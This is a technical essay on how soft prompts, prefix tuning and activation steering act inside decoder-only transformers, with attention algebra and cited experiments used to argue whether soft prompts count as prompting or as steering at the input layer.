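# Soft prompts as activation interventions, and the line between prompting and steering

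## How written prompts, soft prompts and steering vectors enter a language model

Prompting and activation steering are two ways to change what a language model does without retraining it. In prompting, a user puts instructions or examples in front of the input, and the model continues from there. In steering, a program adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the intermediate results it computes as it runs. Soft prompts share features with both. A soft prompt takes the place of a written prompt at the front of the input, but it consists of vectors that an optimization procedure has chosen, and these need not correspond to words.

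Whether a soft prompt counts as prompting or steering depends on how the model processes its input. The models discussed here are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT series. They take in a text and return a probability for every possible next piece of text.

### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer splits the unfinished review "The desserts were very" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, we assume that each word here is one token. The model has an embedding table with one row per vocabulary entry, and each row is a vector of d numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model, 1,600 in the largest). The model looks up the four rows and, in many designs, adds a second vector to each to mark its position. From then on, it works only with these four vectors.

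Each of these vectors starts a residual stream, the vector at a token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. Steering depends on this additive structure, which lets an outside program add a vector that reaches the next layer in the same form as the model's own contributions.

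Leaving out some normalization steps, and with hᵢ for the residual stream at position i, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write a layer as two additions:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ′ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so a prompt can affect later tokens only through attention.

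An attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value at every position. The query at position i meets the key at position j in a dot product, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √dₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. Queries and keys determine how much of position j's value position i receives. One head at "very" might give most of its weight to "desserts" and so bring over the information that the sentence is about food. A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the stream.

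After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, "tasty" might get 12 percent and "bland" 9 percent. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

In the attention sums, j and m never exceed i, so no position uses information from positions to its right. This restriction is called the causal mask. It is necessary in training because a model that could see the next token would learn nothing from predicting it. The mask also ensures that adding text at the end never changes the vectors already computed for earlier positions, so the software can store their keys and values for each layer in a key–value cache and reuse them at every later step. Once the model has processed the prompt, each further step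 computes a single new position, and all the earlier text affects that position through the cached keys and values.

The key-value cache grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that a 100-token instruction takes up roughly 2.5 percent of the cache when the full context is about 4,000 tokens long. When the model generates a new token, it can access the instruction only through those extra keys and values.

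### Four points of entry

Someone who wants a language model to write a positive review would ordinarily put "Write a glowing review:" at the start of the input. This is a hard prompt, meaning one made of real vocabulary tokens. It adds positions to the sequence, and each new position starts from an existing row of the embedding table.

Search procedures can also produce hard prompts, by trying token sequences and keeping those that improve the model's score on a task. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for a prompt that would make a small model classify film reviews as positive or negative. The search returned "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81 percent accuracy. This is a hard prompt because every piece of it is a vocabulary token, even though nobody would write it as an instruction. It is also *fitted*, meaning that it comes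 from optimization against the model's weights rather than from a person describing the task.

A soft prompt is a sequence of k trainable vectors that need not correspond to real tokens. The vectors are placed among the input embeddings of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced this form of the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They stack the k vectors into a matrix P and put it in front of the embedded input X, so the model receives [P; X]. For each labelled training example they compute a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. Backpropagation through the frozen layers gives the gradient of the loss with respect to P, and gradient descent updates only P. By default, they used 100 vectors and 30,000 training steps. For their largest model, which has 11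 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers.

Lester and colleagues used the same method on T5, which, unlike the decoder-only design above, has a separate encoder for the input. They describe the method as a kind of prompting, writing that a soft prompt can be thought of as a fixed prompt of special tokens, where only the embeddings of those tokens can be updated. The vectors can start as random numbers or as copies of real word embeddings. Small models did better with the copies, but the difference disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

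Prefix tuning is a closely related and slightly older method than soft prompting. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, also reserve some positions at the front of the sequence, but they train the keys and values at those positions in every layer. A soft prompt supplies vectors only at the input, and the model computes the keys and values from them. Li and Liang describe later tokens as attending to the prefix as if it were made of "virtual tokens". For one of their tasks, turning tables of restaurant data into sentences, they trained about 250,000 numbers for a model of 345 million weights. Training these numbers directly proved unstable, so they generated them from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

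Li and Liang also tried training only the input embeddings, which amounts to using a soft prompt. On the restaurant task, the full prefix reached a BLEU score of 69.7 (BLEU measures overlap with reference texts, up to 100). Ten trained embeddings reached 62.2, and twenty did no better. Li and Liang concluded that trained embeddings are more expressive than hard prompts, and that prefixes are more expressive than both. This ranking is hard to dispute as a claim about what each method *can* represent, because a trained embedding can always copy a vocabulary row, and in a decoder-only model a trained prefix can copy whatever keys and values a soft prompt would have produced. How much the extra freedom helps in practice probably depends on model size, since Lester and colleagues matched full fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters by training input vectors alone.

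Steering adds no positions. A steering vector is a vector added to the residual stream at a chosen layer and at chosen positions to change behavior:

h becomes h + αv

where v has the same width d as the stream and the number α sets the strength. (The letter v also stands for the values in attention; both uses are standard, and the two have nothing to do with each other.) The layer and positions together make up the insertion point, and practice varies a good deal on the positions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, found that four positions can be enough, the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, with no intervention at all while the model generates its reply.

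If the program adds αv at "very" in layer 10, the residual stream at that position changes in every later layer. This also changes the keys and values that "very" supplies to later tokens, so the effect spreads to positions where nothing was added. Bao and colleagues say that their prompt-only vectors work mainly by implicitly editing the key–value cache. A written prompt acts on later tokens through the same cache, but it adds new entries, whereas a steering vector alters existing ones.

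### Where steering vectors come from

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used gradient descent to adjust a random vector until a frozen GPT-2 gave a target sentence the highest probability they could reach. At test time, they gave the model a beginning-of-sentence token and the vector, and it had to produce the sentence word for word. When they inserted the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model did so almost perfectly for sentences of up to 128 tokens.

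Subramani and colleagues also varied where they inserted the vector. The same procedure scored close to 100 BLEU at the middle layers but only about 34 at the embedding layer, which they suspect captures only low-level information. This is only weak evidence against soft prompts, which also enter at the embedding layer, because the experiment added one vector to existing embeddings, whereas a soft prompt gives the model extra positions to attend to.

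A year later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors without optimization in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient to get the steering vector. A wedding vector built the same way, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to over 90 percent.

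One pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate, since the two differ in more than the intended trait. The usual remedy is to average over many examples, which gives the method called difference in means. Let D₊ be a set of texts with the trait and D₋ a set without it, and let a(x) be the activation at some fixed layer and position when the model processes text x. Then

v = (mean of a(x) over D₊) − (mean of a(x) over D₋)

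For the dessert review, D₊ might hold positive reviews and D₋ negative ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases without matched negative examples, which is to use the entire dataset as D₋. The subtraction then removes whatever the texts have in common. Difference in means involves no loss function and no training, so no optimizer searches for values that produce a wanted output. The vector still depends on the model's weights, because the activations do.

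Bao and colleagues sort current steering vectors into three kinds by origin. Some come from difference in means and similar calculations. Others come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into tens of thousands of candidate features, from which a researcher picks one. The rest are still trained by gradient descent, using a loss on the responses of a frozen model. These trained vectors tend to steer more effectively than those from difference in means. Bao and colleagues train the strength α along with the direction v.

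That last recipe is nearly the same as the one for a soft prompt: freeze the weights, compute a loss on the output, and use the gradient to adjust a few free vectors. Steering vectors and hard prompts can also be fitted, though they don't have to be. The hard prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", for example, was found by search. A soft prompt and a trained steering vector therefore differ only in where they are inserted and whether they add a new position or change an existing one.

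### Prompt or steering vector?

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify soft prompts. Li and Liang cited earlier work by Subramani, on steering an older kind of network, as a precedent for their prefixes. They noted that his method needed a new vector for every sentence while a prefix serves a whole task, but they did not treat it as different in kind. Subramani and colleagues listed Lester's soft prompts under "smart-prompt design", alongside automated searches for words. Turner and colleagues put soft prompting in its own category, "intervening on token embeddings", separate from both prompts and activations. Patel and colleagues call soft prompts activations that come before the input, and think they are closer to constrained fine-tuning than to clever prompting.

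A soft prompt is a fitted vector put into the model's activations, so it could be called either a prompt or a steering vector. One view is that it is steering at the input layer. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) even describes ordinary prompting as activation steering with a different intervention at each token. A second view is that it is a prompt because it adds context for later tokens to attend to, whereas steering, in Zhu and Zhu's contrast, modifies representations that are already there. A third view, suggested by the argument of *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), separates text from free vectors and so groups soft prompts with steering. A fourth, based on *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), is that context and steering both update the same beliefs in the model,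 so the label matters much less.

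## The view that a soft prompt is an activation intervention at the input layer

The input embeddings are the first state of the residual stream, often called layer 0, so a program that sets them is setting activations. On this view, a soft prompt is a kind of steering applied at the input layer, and it has a separate name mainly because it came out of research on prompting. Two mathematical results support this view. The first is that a soft prompt is exactly equivalent to steering on a row of dummy tokens, and the second is that a prompt acts on each attention head by adding a vector to the head's output.

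### Steering a row of placeholders

Suppose a soft prompt consists of k trained vectors p₁, …, pₖ, and a restaurant review follows it. Now give the same frozen model ordinary text instead: k full stops and then the same review. Each full stop has the same embedding e. Before the first layer runs, a program adds pⱼ − e to the residual stream at position j, for each j from 1 to k. The stream at that position becomes

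e + (pⱼ − e) = pⱼ

This is the vector the soft prompt would have put there. The review's embeddings are the same in both runs, and everything the model computes afterwards depends only on these starting vectors and their order. The two runs therefore have identical activations at every layer and give identical predictions.

The choice of placeholder doesn't matter because e cancels. Position information also cancels, because a model that adds a position vector to each embedding adds the same vector in both runs, and a model that encodes position inside attention encodes it the same way at position j in both.

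Replacing each full stop's embedding e with a soft prompt vector pⱼ fits the steering formula h + αv, with v = pⱼ − e and α = 1. Unlike most steering, it uses a separate vector for each position. It also needs the extra positions created by putting full stops in front of the review. Adding those full stops is an ordinary hard prompt, though a useless one, and the steering only covers the step from full stops to soft prompt. A soft prompt is therefore equivalent to adding k positions and applying position-specific steering to them at layer 0.

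This requires the extra positions. The steering can affect the review's tokens only through their attention to the full stops, so if the program blocked that attention, the steering would have no effect on them.

Li and Liang explain that trained embeddings work because their effects travel "upward" through the layers and "rightward" to later tokens. The effects of a steering vector added in a middle layer spread the same way, but through fewer layers. Position matters for trained activations, as it does for steering vectors. When Li and Liang moved their trained activations from the front of the input to the gap between the data table and the sentence to be written, the best BLEU score fell by 1.8 points. They think this is because activations in the gap cannot affect how the model processes the table.

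### What a prompt does inside an attention head

The placeholder identity covers only the input. To see what happens higher up, take one attention head at one token of the review. Write sⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √dₖ) for the head's score at position j before normalization. Let S_prompt be the total of the scores at the prompt positions, and S_input the total at the review positions. Then

output = (Σ_prompt sⱼvⱼ + Σ_input sⱼvⱼ) / (S_prompt + S_input)

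Now let o_prompt be what the head would return if it could attend only to the prompt, which is Σ_prompt sⱼvⱼ / S_prompt, and define o_input in the same way. Let λ be the attention share, the fraction of the token's attention that goes to the prompt:

λ = S_prompt / (S_prompt + S_input)

Substituting these gives

output = (1 − λ) o_input + λ o_prompt

or, rearranged,

output = o_input + λ (o_prompt − o_input)

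The last line has the same form as steering, an original activation plus a vector.

For example, suppose o_input = (1, 0) and o_prompt = (0, 1) at two tokens of the review. At the first token, the prompt's scores add up to 1 and the review's to 4, so λ = 0.2 and the output is (0.8, 0.2). At the second, the prompt's scores still add up to 1 but the review's add up to 49, so λ = 0.02 and the output is (0.98, 0.02). The prompt moves the first output by (−0.2, 0.2) and the second by (−0.02, 0.02), which is the same direction at a tenth of the size.

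A constant vector can't do this. If a program adds (−0.2, 0.2) at both tokens, the first gets the shift it needs and the second gets ten times too much. The average of the two shifts, (−0.11, 0.11), gives the first token about half of what it needs and the second more than five times what it needs. The prompt is still equivalent to adding vectors, but their size depends on the token. Heyman and Vandeputte describe written prompts the same way. This variation in λ is also the main argument for the rival view that a soft prompt is context.

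The direction can also vary when there are several prompt positions, because different tokens attend to different ones and o_prompt changes from token to token. If there is only one prompt position, o_prompt is always that position's value vector, and the prompt moves every token's output some fraction of the way towards it. This is the closest a soft prompt comes to a constant steering vector inside a single head.

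He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this split for prefix tuning. They interpreted it as a change to a hidden state, or activation, and used it to group prefix tuning with adapters and LoRA, two methods not usually called prompting. An adapter is a small trained network inserted between the parts of a frozen model. LoRA adds a trained matrix to a frozen weight matrix, and keeps the number of trained values small by writing the added matrix as a product of two thin ones. All three methods compute a vector Δh and combine it with an existing activation h.

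| Method | The vector Δh | Combined with h as |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | softmax(x W_q P_kᵀ) P_v | (1 − λ)h + λΔh |
| Adapter | ReLU(h W_down) W_up | h + Δh |
| LoRA | x W_down W_up | h + sΔh |
| Steering vector | v, the same at every token | h + αv |

Here x is the input to the layer at the token in question, P_k and P_v are the trained prefix keys and values, W_down and W_up are the thin trained matrices, and s is a fixed scale. The first three rows follow He and colleagues, and the fourth is a steering vector in the same notation. A prefix of k vectors is limited in the same way as an adapter with a k-number bottleneck, since in each case Δh is always a combination of k fixed vectors.

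He and colleagues then tested which parts of these formulas matter. On English-to-Romanian translation, a prefix of 30 vectors per layer reached a BLEU score of 35.2. When they replaced the weighted average with plain addition, h + Δh, and retrained, the score was 34.9. This is good evidence for the intervention view, because turning the prefix into an added vector barely lowered the score. However, Δh could still vary from token to token, so we can infer little from this result about constant vectors.

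BitFit gives a rough idea of how well constant vectors work, because it trains only the model's bias terms, which are vectors that the model adds identically at every position. In the same translation test, BitFit scored 26.4, while soft prompts scored 21.0. All three methods trained about 0.1 percent as many numbers as the model has weights. If soft prompts are steering at layer 0, then layer 0 was a poor insertion point for this model, and even constant vectors spread over all the layers did better. The results of Lester and colleagues suggest that the gap might close in larger models.

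The split applies to soft prompts as well as to prefix tuning. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for soft prompts in image models. In those models the prompt positions also attend to the image, so the prompt's activations change with the input and the formula needs a second weight, β, for that attention. In a decoder-only model with the prompt at the front, the causal mask sets β to zero, so at each layer the prompt positions act like a fixed prefix computed from p₁, …, pₖ.

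From the second layer up, though, o_input differs from what the head would have returned without the prompt, because lower layers have already mixed some of the prompt into the review's own activations. The split is exact within a layer, but it isolates only the prompt's direct contribution at that layer.

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the intervention reading further. They describe a prefix as scaling down the original attention output and adding vectors that depend on the query. They attribute prefix tuning's weak results on recent models to the scaling, so their version leaves the original output unchanged and adds φ(q)ᵀM to it, where φ is a fixed function of the query and M is a trained matrix. Across six tests with few training examples, it beat ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4 percentage points on average. Some of the gain probably comes from M having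 more freedom than a set of prefix vectors.

Zhu and Zhu proved that steering can work without the extra positions in the limited case of one head in one layer, with all other activations fixed. They compare a run that has one added prompt token with a run in which a program shifts the activation of an existing token. The right shift changes the existing token's value to the weighted average of the two tokens' values and raises its score until it gets as much attention as the two would have had together. This requires a direction in the residual stream that changes the token's score without changing its value.

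The match holds for one query and for a family of similar ones. For other queries, the bound on the error grows in proportion to their distance from that family. When Zhu and Zhu measured the error in the model OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts tended to produce larger errors. They do not claim that the match extends to a whole model generating text.

### Context as a change to the weights

Another result expresses the effect of context as a change to the model's weights. In Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, the starting point is the MLP that follows attention in each layer. Let a be the attention output at some token without the context, a + δ the output with it, and W the MLP's first weight matrix. They look for a change ΔW that lets the model drop the context without the MLP receiving anything different:

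(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a column times a row, so it can only change the output along one direction. In the example above, with W as the identity matrix, the first token has a = (1, 0) and δ = (−0.2, 0.2). The first column of ΔW is then (−0.2, 0.2) and the second is zero, so the changed weights turn (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.2). The second token needs a ΔW that is ten times smaller.

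The result has several conditions:

- The vector a must not be zero, because the formula divides by its squared length.
- Dherin and colleagues match the numbers that enter the MLP's nonlinear part. Other weight changes might give the same final output by a different path, and they do not look for those.
- Many matrices satisfy the equation. The formula gives the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries.
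- The simple version leaves out skip connections, the additions that carry the residual stream past each part of a layer. With skip connections, the model also needs δ itself added to a bias at the end of the layer.
- Each ΔW works for one token only. The next token needs a new one.

The extra bias in the fourth condition matters most for the intervention view because, in a transformer with skip connections, the context acts partly by adding a vector to the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues note the similarity to steering vectors. They extended the result to a stack of layers and checked it on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Because the result is an algebraic identity, this check mainly rules out numerical problems. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates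 in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved a version for the design of Google's Gemma models, under the further condition that a certain vector inside the MLP has no zero entries. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions.

Dherin and colleagues call these weight changes implicit because no model computes them. The changes describe a different computation that would have given the same output.

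*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) works out the best change to use when every token has to share the same one. The added vector with the smallest squared error is the average of δ over many tokens, which is the mean attention output with the instruction minus the mean without it. This is difference in means, the standard recipe for a steering vector, so that recipe also gives the best constant approximation to what a prompt adds at that point in the layer. In the example, the average is (−0.11, 0.11), which fits neither token well.

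Mazzawi and colleagues combined this vector with a shared matrix for each layer and tested the result on Gemma 3 1B. The patched model matched the prompted one at 100 percent on sums and products of short lists, and did about as well at removing toxic language from comments. But accuracy at naming a country's capital fell from 79 percent with the instruction to 47.6 percent with the patch. Performance also dropped sharply when a question was worded differently from the examples used to create the patch. A fixed intervention can apparently replace a simple instruction, but it performs much worse when the right answer depends on the details of the input.

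Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found a similar limit by measuring activations. They gave six models the same texts or images under two written prompts, for example one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion. They then looked for a single map that would turn the last input token's activations under the first prompt into those under the second. A constant shift, or a rotation with uniform scaling, explained much of the change, but neither can regroup the stories by emotion because both preserve the relative distances between stories. The simplest map that nearly recovered the new grouping was an affine one, which can mix and stretch dimensions freely. So even at one position and one layer, changing the prompt does more than add a constant vector.

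### Written words satisfy the identity too

The main objection to the intervention view is that it may make all prompting count as steering. The placeholder argument doesn't require pⱼ to be trained, so it applies equally to the embeddings of a written instruction such as "Write a glowing review:", which would also be steering at layer 0. Any edit to a text would count too, since changing "good" to "bad" adds the embedding of "bad" minus the embedding of "good" at one position. The word "steering" would then no longer pick out a technique.

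The weight-update result has the same problem. Dherin and colleagues say that their equations hold for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so the equations can't explain what is special about soft prompts in a trained one.

Defenders of the view can reply that written tokens allow very few values of pⱼ. In the smallest GPT-2 model, a written token's embedding has to be one of the 50,257 rows in the embedding table, which are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. Fitting can move pⱼ anywhere in that space, so pⱼ has the same freedom as a trained steering vector.

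Some evidence suggests that the freedom matters. In early trials, Li and Liang found that GPT-2 and BART failed when given plain instructions, such as a request to summarize a table in one sentence, but their trained input vectors reached a moderate score on the restaurant task. They treat that score as an upper bound for any search over real words, since such a search tries only some of the vectors available to gradient descent. The bound isn't strict in practice, because gradient descent may miss the best vectors.

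*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes trained prefixes as unlike anything in the model's training data and says they produce equally unusual internal states. The prefixes could steer even untrained networks, but they had limits. If a network has learned to predict tosses of coins that could have any bias, no prefix, trained or written, can make it an ideal predictor for a coin known to have one of two particular biases, because the frozen weights still determine how the network updates on each toss.

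The reply does restore a difference between typing a prompt and fitting one, but I would not count it as a defense of the original view. The difference is in which vectors are allowed, and it has nothing to do with layer 0 or addition, which were supposed to make a soft prompt a case of steering. Training runs that start from real word embeddings show the problem. The soft prompt is a hard prompt until the first update and stops being one afterward, even though the vectors have barely moved and the model processes them in the same way. Anyone who thinks that this update changed something important is distinguishing text from free vectors.

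The identity still has narrower uses. It shows that a model has no separate machinery for soft prompts, so any software that can add vectors at layer 0 can run one. Any general result about what position-specific additions at layer 0 can or can't do also applies to soft prompts. The identity also gives a fair baseline for experiments. Comparing a soft prompt with k placeholder tokens isolates the effect of the fitted values, whereas comparing it with the bare input also includes the effect of k extra positions to attend to. But the identity does not make a soft prompt equivalent to a vector added to the user's own tokens, and it leaves open whether the model treats the fitted vectors as something like an instruction.

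## The view that a soft prompt is still context, read through attention

On the rival view, a soft prompt is context because it adds positions in front of the user's tokens and leaves those tokens' embeddings unchanged. Later tokens attend to it as they would to a written instruction, and it affects each token only to the extent that the token attends to it. Bao (2026), in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, leaves soft prompts out of a comparison of steering methods because they expand the context instead of modifying representations in place.

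The attention share λ varies with the prompt, each token's query, and what else the token can attend to. This variation supports the view that a soft prompt is still context, read through attention.

### From input vectors to stored keys and values

In a decoder-only model, a soft prompt works just as well without passing through layer 0 at run time, even though the intervention view places it at that layer.

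Suppose the vectors p₁, …, pₖ come before a review. Under the causal mask, the prompt positions attend only to one another, so their activations after the first layer depend only on p₁, …, pₖ and the frozen weights. These activations are the second layer's inputs at those positions, so the same is true after the second layer and every later one. The keys and values at the prompt positions are therefore the same for every review, at every layer.

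A program can run the model once on the soft prompt alone, save these keys and values, and delete the vectors. It can then run the model on only the review, using the saved keys and values. In the first layer, each review token has the same embedding as it would with the soft prompt present and attends to the same keys and values, so its attention output is the same. The MLP processes each position separately, so its output is the same too. The second layer therefore receives the same inputs, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the final prediction is unchanged.

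Petrov, Torr and Bibi use this equivalence in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) to show that prefix tuning can do whatever a soft prompt can. Li, Yang and colleagues prove the equivalence in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) and add the condition that the review must keep the position numbers it had behind the prompt, starting at k + 1. In their test on a three-layer model, the two computations agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵ with this offset and differed by 1.3 without it.

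The saved entries contain far more numbers than the prompt. Ten prompt vectors for the smallest GPT-2 model contain 7,680 numbers, while their cache holds 184,320, because each of the 12 layers stores a key and a value of 768 numbers at each position. Prefix tuning can choose all the cached numbers freely, whereas a soft prompt can only produce the combinations that the frozen model computes from its k·d inputs. With one layer and one prompt vector p, for example, the key W_K p and the value W_V p both come from p, so choosing the key restricts the value. Li and colleagues note that prefix tuning is strictly more flexible in this small case, but they do not prove it for deep decoders in general.

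"Input layer" therefore describes where the trained numbers enter the model. The soft prompt can affect later tokens at every layer, because they can attend to its cached entries there. By contrast, a steering vector added at layer 10 has no effect on layers 1 to 9.

The equivalence depends on the prompt coming first and on the causal mask. If the soft prompt follows the review, its positions attend to the review, so its keys and values change from one review to the next. The same happens in an encoder with two or more layers, where every position can attend to every other. A fixed set of stored entries therefore couldn't replace a soft prompt in T5, the model on which Lester and colleagues introduced soft prompts. The context view can still accommodate T5, because the model's representations of the words in a written prompt also depend on the rest of the text.

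### What a prompt can't change within a layer

Suppose a head at "very" gives 60 percent of its attention to "desserts", 10 percent to "The", 10 percent to "were" and 20 percent to "very" itself. Now a prompt takes a fifth of the total. The original scores sⱼ stay the same, and only the denominator of the softmax grows:

sⱼ / (S_prompt + S_input) = (1 − λ) · sⱼ / S_input

With λ = 0.2, the four weights become 48, 8, 8 and 16 percent. "Desserts" still gets six times as much attention as "The". Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can't change the relative attention among input tokens within a layer, and can only shift the layer's attention output. They confirmed this in the first layer of a LLaMA model. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

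The direction of this shift is the same for every token when the prefix is a single vector, but it can vary from token to token when there are several. A prefix of k vectors could therefore in principle hold k separate pieces of information for different tokens to attend to, much as a written prompt does.

Attention to trained prefixes seems to vary little with the input. Petrov and colleagues examined some and found that each prefix position received nearly the same attention whatever the input. They suspect a conflict in training, because the same vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that points in a useful direction. To the extent that other prefixes behave this way, the finding favors the intervention view, since a prefix that gets constant attention adds nearly the same vector everywhere.

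Steering does not have the same limit within a layer. Suppose a program adds v to the residual stream at every review token just before the layer's attention. Ignoring normalization and position encoding, the score between a query q and a key kⱼ becomes

(q + W_Q v) · (kⱼ + W_K v) = q · kⱼ + (W_Q v) · kⱼ + terms that are equal for all j

Terms that are equal for every token cancel in the softmax, but (W_Q v) · kⱼ differs from token to token, so the right v could make "very" attend more to "The" than to "desserts" in that same layer.

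This difference disappears one layer later. Petrov and colleagues work through a simplified two-layer model without MLPs, skip connections or normalization. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output at token i without the prefix, μ the value of a single prefix vector, and λᵢ the prefix's attention share at token i. The second layer then receives (1 − λᵢ)tᵢ + λᵢμ. If H combines that layer's query and key matrices, its score between tokens i and j is, up to a constant factor,

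(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − λᵢ)λⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + λᵢλⱼ μᵀHμ

The second term has the same form as (W_Q v) · kⱼ, with μ in place of v. It can make some tokens attract more attention, so from the second layer up, the prefix redirects attention the way an added vector would. The matrix H stays fixed, so neither a prefix nor a steering vector can change the layer's rule for matching queries with keys.

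### Selecting a skill and learning one

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers they trained. A one-layer, one-head model learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then raised its accuracy at sorting in descending order to 85 percent, but training a one-vector prefix for the same task left accuracy at zero. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

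A second model, with one layer and four heads, was trained on an equal mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Since the input didn't indicate the task, the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A separate one-vector prefix for each task raised accuracy to between 90 and 98 percent.

In a 40-layer model with the same training, a learned prefix of 12 vectors reached 93 percent accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one, which combines two familiar tasks. It reached only 1 percent on a task that was new to the model, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, a 12-vector prefix scored zero on this counting task, while LoRA with exactly as many trained values reached 92 percent, so the number of trained values alone doesn't explain the prefix's failure.

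These results fit the idea that a soft prompt works like an instruction, which can only draw on abilities the model already has. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* reaches a similar position from theory, by treating a prompt as evidence that a trained predictor conditions on. But a steering vector could also select an existing skill, and Petrov and colleagues explain the four-task result as a shift in activations. They found that, with a prefix in place, the activations at the last input position formed a separate cluster for each task, and they suggest that the MLP then picks the matching answer.

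The counting failure is also harder to explain than the sorting failure, because the single-layer limit can't fully account for it in a 40-layer model, where prefixes can redirect attention from the second layer up. The April 2024 revision of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* changed the abstract's description of soft prompts and prefixes from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning to "potentially less expressive". By then the same researchers had shown that a prefix alone can make a transformer with certain specially chosen weights approximate any function from sequences to sequences. Such a model already contains a general way to look up answers in its prefix, which ordinary language models probably lack.

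### Competition between the prompt and the input

Wang and colleagues doubt that fixed attention patterns cause the weakness of prefix tuning, and they offer a different explanation. They found that prefixes visibly changed the attention maps of two modern language models but still performed badly. This evidence is thin, since the maps come from only the final layer and one example per dataset. It is also compatible with the two-layer calculation above, which predicts that attention patterns change in every layer except the lowest.

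Their own explanation is that the prefix and the input compete for the same attention. If every position gets an equal score, a prefix of 32 vectors, the length they used, takes half of the attention when the input has 32 tokens and 0.8 percent when it has 4,000. The prefix may therefore outweigh a short input and have almost no effect on a long one. A written instruction faces the same competition, but a steering vector does not, because αv has the same magnitude however many tokens surround it.

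The measurements fit the first half of this argument. Wang and colleagues compared activations in layer 18 of a Qwen model with and without a trained prefix, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.88 for prefixes of 16 vectors, 0.82 for 32 and 0.80 for 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. Li and Liang had already found that longer prefixes improved performance only up to a point, about 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for turning tables into sentences, after which it fell slightly.

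The second half has less support. Prefix tuning did especially badly at naming the emotion in Reddit comments. With LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it scored 5.6 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for LoRA. Reddit comments are usually short, so long inputs are very unlikely to have caused the poor result.

In He and colleagues' translation experiment, replacing the weighted average with plain addition removed the competition but did not improve the score, which also counts against the explanation. The models and amounts of training data differ too much for this to refute Wang and colleagues, who trained on a single example per class. But the result makes the extra freedom of the matrix M a more likely source of their gains. Their own analysis supports this, since the vectors their method added were spread over many more directions than those from an ordinary prefix.

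### A prefix always takes some attention

Setting α to zero in h + αv gives back the original model exactly. A prefix has no equivalent setting because the exponential in the softmax is always positive, which keeps λ above zero.

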